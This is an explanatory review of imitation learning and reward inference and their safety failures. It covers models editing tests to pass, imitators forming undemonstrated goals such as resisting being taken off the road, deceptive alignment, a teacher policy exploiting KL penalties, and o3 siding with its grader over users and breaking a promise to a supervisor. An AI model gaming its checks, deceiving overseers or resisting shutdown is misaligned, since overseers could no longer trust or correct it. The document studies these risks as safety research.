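Damani and colleagues did not compare VARL with conditioned imitation, but a simple calculation suggests what to expect. Suppose that 10 of 100 answers cheat, that cheats always pass the flawed checker, and that honest answers pass 60% of the time, a figure chosen for illustration. Plain cloning would reproduce the 10% cheating rate. Keeping only the answers that pass leaves 10 cheats and 54 honest answers, which raises the rate to 10/64, or about 16%. Conditioning on a success label gives the same figure, which is the maximum under Russo's formula at a pass rate of 64%.

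The share of cheats is higher on problems the model can't solve honestly, because every passing answer to those is a cheat. The share also grows if the trainer repeats the procedure. Each round multiplies the odds of cheating by 1/0.6, so the share passes one half in the fifth round and reaches about 95% after ten. This assumes honest answers keep passing 60% of the time, but training on successes should raise that rate, which would slow the growth.

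Reinforcement learning with a small KL penalty should, in theory, also stop at 16%. The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano et al., 2026) gives the exact solution, which multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β), where β is the penalty's coefficient, and then rescales the results. With β = 0.01, a pass multiplies an answer's weight by e¹⁰⁰, so rescaling leaves the failures with almost no probability and the passing answers in their original proportions.

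The trained models cheated far more than that, and the objective barely penalized it. A policy that always cheats, in the same ways as the original model, has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.3 from it. At β = 0.01 the penalty is 0.023, compared with a reward of 1 for passing. The exact solution's penalty is 0.004, so it scores only about 0.02 higher. Editing the tests works on every problem, whereas honest arithmetic has to succeed on each one separately, so training presumably found the edit first, and moving away from it would then have raised the score very little. Success conditioning limits by construction how much cheating can grow in each round, but this kind of penalty does so only if training finds the exact optimum.

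A trainer who knows about the cheating has better options. A detector that catches nine in ten cheats would leave one cheat among 90 honest answers, or about 1%. The trainer could also label the cheats and ask for honest answers when the model is used, which keeps whatever else those examples teach. Inoculation prompting would add an instruction such as "change the tests so that they pass", but someone has to suspect test editing to write that instruction. VARL did not require anyone to identify the cheating, but it did require most demonstrations to be honest and the discriminator to have access to the evidence.

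### What each method needs and how it fails

| Method | Data | Interaction | What limits the objective | Typical failure | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Demonstrations | None | No separate reward, but any input can become a cue | Drift and wrong cues | Predicts held-out actions well, performs badly when it acts |
| Reward on listed features | Demonstrations and a feature list | Practice runs | The list | Ignores whatever the list leaves out | Feature totals match, individual decisions look wrong |
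| Learned reward, then frozen | Demonstrations and the learner's own runs | Practice runs | Penalties on the reward and the policy | Over-optimisation | Reward keeps rising, and the learner outscores the expert |
| Refitted discriminator, as in RARO | Demonstrations | Practice runs with repeated refitting | What the discriminator can see | Copies shared accidents, or training becomes unstable | Swings in length or style, odd behaviour in new conditions |
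| Discriminator and checker, as in VARL | Mostly good demonstrations and a checker | Practice runs with repeated refitting | The checker and the discriminator's input | Keeps cheats that are common in the demonstrations | Passes the checker, fails a stricter test |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | Demonstrations | Short samples from the model | The frozen model's features | Probably copies shared accidents | Tests outside the training conditions |
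| Success conditioning | Runs marked as successes or failures | None beyond collecting the runs | The success rate, in each round | Rewards luck and cheating, or barely changes the policy | Success rises while a stricter test does not |
| Inoculation prompting | Demonstrations and a description of the trait | None | The trait that the prompt names | Trait returns in related contexts | Tests with prompts similar to the training prompt |

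The difference in the resources these methods need is less clear than it appears in the table. Practice is quick and easy for a language model writing short answers, but expensive and sometimes dangerous for a car. A trainer who can describe the unwanted trait can often avoid the work of inferring a reward by using a label or a filter. Otherwise, a discriminator may be more useful, provided the trait is rare in the demonstrations and increases during training.

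### Inferring a goal, then conditioning on it

Reward inference and conditioned imitation can also work together. Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2025), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, use inverse reinforcement learning to choose the label for a goal-conditioned policy. The method has three steps:

1. The learner explores without any demonstrations, sets itself goals and practises reaching them by reinforcement learning.
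2. It trains a second network to guess the goal from a run. Its own practice supplies the examples, since it knows which goal it was pursuing each time.
3. Given one demonstration of a new task, it infers the demonstrator's goal and runs its policy with that goal, without further training.

The space of possible rewards is much smaller than in ordinary IRL, because the only thing left to infer is which state the expert wanted to reach. The inference still has to separate what people want from what they pass through on the way. Wantlin and colleagues give the example of someone who takes a six-hour flight to a three-hour wedding, and who doesn't enjoy flights twice as much as weddings. Their formula for the probability of a goal g after seeing a run is proportional to

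prior probability of g × exp(reward that the run earns for g) / Z(g),

where Z(g) adds up the exponential of that reward over all possible runs, weighted by how likely the environment makes each one. Suppose most trips in a town cross the same roundabout, and few go to the lake. A drive that crosses the roundabout and ends at the lake earns some reward for either goal. But nearly any drive would earn the reward for the roundabout, so Z is large for that goal and the drive is weak evidence for it. Wantlin and colleagues prove that their method identifies the right goal when the expert really is pursuing one, and that an earlier method, which skipped this correction, does not. Theirs also outperformed earlier methods on standard benchmarks whose tasks were not designed around goals.

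In conditioned imitation, the definition of a goal limits which objectives the learner can acquire, as the feature list does in reward inference. If goals are states that include the light level, the learner may infer from a drive that ended at dusk that the driver wanted to be home at dusk, and wait for evening before arriving. Defining goals by position alone prevents this, but it also excludes aims that are not places. If a driver gives cyclists plenty of room on the way home, the learner infers only where home is, and its policy may pass much closer to cyclists on its own route.

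## Whether an imitator can form goals nobody demonstrated

A cloned policy might contain something like a reward function, even though it has no separate one. Often the best way to predict a driver's next turn is to work out where the driver is going and plan a route there. A network that learned to predict drivers this way would have a goal and a planner in its weights, although its training only required it to copy the driver's actions. Researchers disagree about whether such a goal could differ from the driver's in a way that matters.

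### A planner inside the copy

Krueger (2019) argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that an imitator could form goals nobody demonstrated. A flexible model that favours simple explanations should learn to imitate human decisions by approximating the process that produces them, which involves planning. Because the approximation won't be exact, the model may learn to plan for different goals from the person's. In Krueger's example, a person plans only a limited distance ahead, and the model imitating them learns to plan without that limit.

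Suppose a half-hour service at a certain garage would shorten every later trip by one minute. A planner that considers only today's trip has no reason to stop there, but one that considers the next 100 trips would stop, because the service saves 100 minutes and takes only 30. If none of the recorded routes pass the garage, both planners predict the recordings equally well. A planner that counts all future trips would also have a reason to prevent anyone from taking the car off the road, since that would end those trips, even though no driver demonstrated that aim.

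In *Learn policies or goals?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano discusses a related objection that others had raised to one of his proposals. They argued that goals can be easier to learn than policies, because the simplest description of a policy is often a goal plus a model of the world. Swamy and colleagues' experiments fit this view, since a reward was easier to learn than a policy in them. If the view is right, a learner that looks for simple descriptions will tend to find goals even when its trainer only wants a policy.

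Christiano was defending an agent that takes whatever action its overseer would approve of. He replied that this agent could infer people's goals to predict their approval, and ignore an inferred goal whenever it predicted that people would object. An imitator could treat inferred goals the same way. If the driver would turn back in fog, a good imitator predicts that the driver will turn back, whatever the destination. Krueger worries that a learner might pick up the goal and miss such exceptions.

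Krueger was unsure how much the problem matters. Small mistakes in imitating a person may be harmless, and developers might be able to restrict the model so that it can't contain a planner. There is also little direct evidence that imitators form goals nobody demonstrated. Emergent misalignment shows that fine-tuned models can misbehave in ways that don't appear in their training answers, but it doesn't show that they plan towards goals of their own.

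### A good copy would not do what no person has done

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, consider only the most extreme outcome, in which an advanced imitator of humans causes human extinction. They argue that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that if they did, very few people would accept human extinction. A system that took control and then allowed extinction would therefore be imitating people much worse than an advanced imitator should. They then answer six counterarguments, including Krueger's.

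Cohen and Hutter restate Krueger's argument in terms of optimal behaviour. "Do this task optimally" is often simpler to describe than "do this task as a person would", so an imitator might learn the optimal version from recordings in which the two look the same. They reply that a model has to explain all of its data, and a model in which people act like people in most situations and like perfect optimisers in a few would be oddly complicated. The data also contains no examples of people taking over the world to make sure that a task succeeded.

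The garage example shows when this reply works. Suppose the limit on planning takes ten extra bits to describe, so a learner that favours short descriptions initially treats the unlimited planner as 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as probable. Suppose also that the limited planner drives past the garage with probability 0.99 and the unlimited one with probability 0.1. Each recording of a driver passing the garage then shifts the odds towards the limited planner by a factor of 9.9. Four recordings shift them by a factor of about 9,600, which outweighs the initial 1,024. Recordings from roads without a garage would not shift the odds, however many there were.

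The reply is therefore strong for a model trained on a large share of everything people have written, which includes many examples of people neglecting the long term. It is weaker for a policy trained on one narrow task. The calculation also assumes that the learner compares complete explanations, but a neural network changes gradually and might learn to plan before it learns the limits on human planning. Cohen and Hutter expect an advanced learning algorithm to correct such an error if a better explanation is only a small change away. Even then, the network would have the wrong planner for part of training.

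Another of the six arguments comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2023 that anything able to simulate a person reasoning from ends to means must itself contain that ability. The worry is that this planning component would find that controlling people is the best way to achieve its ends. Cohen and Hutter point out that a planning component only turns a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects into a plan. If it works out which emails a person would send to get computers manufactured, no computers get made until someone sends those emails. Developers now connect language models to email and other tools, so a model's output can take effect directly. Even then, the imitator outputs its prediction of what the person would do, and the planning component is only one input to that prediction.

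The most elaborate argument adapts a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues on *deceptive alignment*. In this story, a component with its own goal forms inside the network. It realises that training will alter it if the network imitates badly, so it makes the network imitate well until training ends, and then pursues its goal. Cohen and Hutter make two replies:

- The component has no reason to believe in a world that continues after the next training update. Training selects it only for helping with the current prediction.
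- Some other part of the network must be computing what a person would do, and during training the component's only useful job is to approve that part's answer. A fixed "yes" would do this equally well, so training should gradually replace the component or put its weights to better use.

They say this argument isn't conclusive. It depends on the network's design and becomes more complicated if the component shares weights with the part that imitates. They also note that the 2019 paper's examples involve reinforcement learning, in which a system's actions affect what it is trained on next.

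### Where the recordings run out

Cohen and Hutter's case depends on the imitator being accurate in situations unlike any in its data. Nobody has ever had the means to take over the world, so the fact that nobody has done it is weak evidence about what people would do if they could. An AI system that works much faster than a person, or runs as thousands of copies, may have options that no demonstrator had. This objection doesn't refute the claim that very few people would accept extinction, but that claim is a prediction about people in a position no one has ever been in. Even if it is true, an imitator could do lesser harm, since some people would presumably abuse that much power.

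In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the greatest concern is this kind of case, in which an AI has more ability and reach than the people it learned from. According to the paper, getting an imitator of humans to behave well in all contexts is an open problem. Part of the difficulty is that people have goals too and are not always benign, so even a perfect copy could do harm.

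An imitator also has to guess in unfamiliar situations, and it can rarely rule out any action completely. Suppose the person it imitates would never take a certain disastrous action, but the imitator gives that action a probability of one in 10,000 in each new situation. After 10,000 new situations, the chance that the imitator has taken the action at least once is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

### Asking when plausible models disagree

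Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that asks for help instead of guessing. It starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior probability, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At each decision it does the following:

1. It ranks the models by their current probability. It keeps a model if that probability is at least α times the combined probability of the model itself and all those ranked above it.
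2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
3. These minimums usually add up to less than 1. It uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose it has kept two models of a driver who is about to pass an obstacle.

| | Pass on the left | Pass on the right | Ask the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | – |
| Model 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | – |
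| Imitator | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If model 1 is correct, the imitator itself chooses to pass on each side no more often than the driver would. Including the driver's answers when the imitator asks, the car passes on the right with probability 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.39, compared with 0.30 if the driver made every decision. If the true model is among those kept, an action at any single decision is at most 1 + (probability of asking) times as likely as it would be under the driver, so an action the driver would never take still has probability zero.

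Suppose model 1 always drives past the garage, while model 2 contains Krueger's unlimited planner and stops there half the time. If their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, an imitator that averaged the two would stop at the garage 5% of the time. An imitator using the minimum rule never stops there on its own. It drives past half the time and asks the driver the other half, and each time the driver answers "drive past", model 2 loses probability. With α = 0.2, however, the imitator would already have dropped model 2, because 0.1 is less than 0.2 × (0.9 + 0.1). Dropping model 2 does no harm here, but it would if model 2 were correct.

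Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove three main things about this imitator. Let w be the prior probability of the true model.

- The true model stays among those kept forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. If w is one in a million and α is one in 100 million, that is 99%.
- While it stays, there is an upper limit on how likely the imitator is to cause any event that would have been unlikely under the demonstrator. This limit falls to zero as the event's probability under the demonstrator does. The result assumes that the world responds in the same way to an action whoever chose it.
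- The imitator asks less and less often. If one cubes the probability of asking at each step and adds up the results over all time, the expected total is finite.

Earlier guarantees, including DAgger's, assumed that the learner could restart the task many times. This one covers a learner that cannot restart, such as one with only a single car to drive.

A test of the method simulated a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator had about half a million possible models of the agent, and a client would quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 of which brought a request, the imitator asked for help 487 times on average. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

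### What the guarantee requires

All of these results assume that the true model of the demonstrator is on the imitator's list. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept that this is often unrealistic, since any computer model of a person will be wrong somewhere. They suggest that the method might still be safe if the best model on the list rarely causes the bad event, but they have not proved it. If the most probable model keeps changing among several imperfect ones, the best of them could drop out. The designer also has to set α well below w without knowing w, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda offer no general way to estimate it.

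The number of questions is another difficulty. The bound on the total of the cubed probabilities is

number of actions × (24/w + 12) / α³.

The travel agent simulation had 17 possible actions and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. If its models all started equally probable, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to help estimate the number of questions the imitator asked, which was 487.

*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (Cohen, 2021) presented the method online as a way to limit what a hidden planner inside an imitator could accomplish. Much of the discussion that followed was about how many questions the imitator would need to ask. Christiano worried about models that predict the person perfectly until the moment they act harmfully. An honest model might take 100 more bits to describe than a harmful one, which leaves room for about 2¹⁰⁰ harmful models at least as probable as the honest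 one. If each began to act harmfully at a different moment, the imitator might need a separate question for each, or about 10³⁰ questions.

Cohen thought this very unlikely because most wrong models make ordinary mistakes early on, so each answer should eliminate a large share of them. If every answer halved the number, 100 questions would reduce 2¹⁰⁰ models to one. Harmful models would also tend to depart from the person's behavior at the same few important moments, when a single question could expose many of them. Cohen also expected a harmful model to be longer than an honest one, because it has to predict what the person would do and also determine when to do something else. Christiano replied that a complete program can be shorter than one of its parts, for example when it finds that part by running a search, and they did not settle the matter.

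Evan Hubinger, the 2019 paper's lead author, first objected that the method assumed the difficulty away, then withdrew the objection and said he was more excited about the work. He still doubted that developers would use anything like it, because tracking many complete models takes so much computation that they will prefer ordinary neural network training, which produces one model at a time. Training several networks and comparing them may not help much either. Networks trained in the same way tend to make the same mistakes, so they could all agree on a harmful action, and the imitator would not ask for help. Cohen agreed that neural networks are a harder case, because they lack the bounds on prediction errors that the proof relies on.

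### Why a KL penalty towards an imitator is weaker

Developers usually train a language model to imitate text and then improve it by reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty for moving away from the imitator. They hope the penalty will stop the model from doing things that people would not do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show why the penalty may fail even when the demonstrators are entirely trustworthy.

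The penalty measures the learner's distance from the imitator, which can be small even when its distance from the demonstrator is infinite. Suppose a driver never crosses a solid line, and an imitator of that driver assigns a 1% probability to crossing it. The imitator is good by the usual measure, because the KL divergence from driver to imitator is only −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01. If a learner also crosses the line 1% of the time, it matches the imitator and its penalty is zero. But the KL divergence from learner to driver is infinite, because the learner sometimes does what the driver never does.

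Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it searches for such gaps. For any model of the demonstrator, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then switches to maximising reward. Data from before the event can't be used to distinguish the two. If the switch takes 20 extra bits to describe, a Bayesian imitator that favours short descriptions must give the second model at least 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, of the first one's probability. The reinforcement learner can wait for the event and then act as the second model does. It then incurs a single penalty of about ln 2²⁰ ≈ 14, however long it goes on maximising reward.

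More demonstrations hardly help. They leave fewer simple events that have never happened, but Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that, as demonstrations accumulate, the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, a hundred thousand hours of recorded driving would still omit some situation that is easy to describe.

They tested part of this argument on the language model Mixtral, which played a student in a conversation. A second policy played the teacher and earned reward when another model judged the student's replies to be positive. They capped the teacher policy's total KL divergence from Mixtral at a fixed amount for each 256-token conversation.

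With a KL allowance of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half a point. Empty turns are very short, so the teacher could collect many half-points. Most of the KL divergence came at the beginning, when the teacher switched to silence, and staying silent added almost none. With an allowance of 10, the teacher did this only some of the time. An allowance of 10 is enough for the teacher to always do something that the imitator does once in e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 conversations, and the researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would behave like this.

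GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the original Mixtral teacher to the model with an allowance of 20 in 89% of comparisons, and to the model with an allowance of 10 in 85%. The experiment shows that a learner can amplify a simple behaviour that people would rarely show. It doesn't test the claim that policies with nearly the highest possible reward are usually simple, which the theory also depends on. KL penalties also failed to contain cheating in the VARL experiments, although the demonstrations there already included some.

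Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose measuring the penalty from the imitator that asks for help. Its probabilities are never higher than the demonstrator's while the true model is among those kept, so a policy that is close to it must be at least as close to the demonstrator. In the garage example, the penalty for ever stopping there would be infinite. But nobody yet has a practical way to compute this imitator for a language model. The researchers suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a step toward one, though they hesitate to rely on such a group where a mistake could be catastrophic. The stricter penalty also makes it hard for a system to do much better than people, because the system avoids everything a person might not do.

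### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to aim for the reward itself. During training, a *grader*, such as another model or a set of tests, scores each answer. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that does whatever the grader rewards behaves the same as one that does what the developers want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) devised a way to test whether a model follows its grader over its users. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewards a certain style of code and that users prefer the opposite style. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style that its grader rewards according to the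 documents, the model is following the grader over the users. The documents never described an AI acting on these preferences, so the copies had no such behaviour to imitate.

They applied this test to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more strongly with the grader, whether it conflicted with the users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of the other parties, the model's preference changed comparatively little over training. The trend was clear on some tests, but the evidence was mixed on two of the four main ones.

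Another test examined honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it then needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
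| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before reading any documents, so documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task changed little. Documents saying that the grader rewards honesty made the model keep its promise nearly every time. Its honesty depended mainly on what it thought the grader rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, had similar results.

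Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but on three of four tests it wrongly suggested that a model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They also considered whether later versions of o3 might learn more from the documents, and concluded that this did not explain the trend. The results come from a single training run, and a model that had also had safety training might behave differently.

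None of these experiments used a reward inferred from demonstrations, so the result may not apply to inverse reinforcement learning. It plausibly does, because a discriminator is also a grader, and Højmark and colleagues expect tracking the grader to earn a high reward under almost any reward function. If a policy trained by a method such as RARO learned to aim at satisfying the critic, it would have an objective that no expert demonstrated, and its answers could still look just like the expert's.

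The o3 result may not carry over to RARO or VARL. That run was far larger than the experiments with those methods, which used models of a few billion parameters that may not represent their grader at all. A discriminator that the trainers keep refitting is also harder to learn about than a fixed set of tests. Researchers could check by training a policy against a discriminator, then giving two copies of it documents that make opposite claims about what the discriminator rewards and what the expert wanted.
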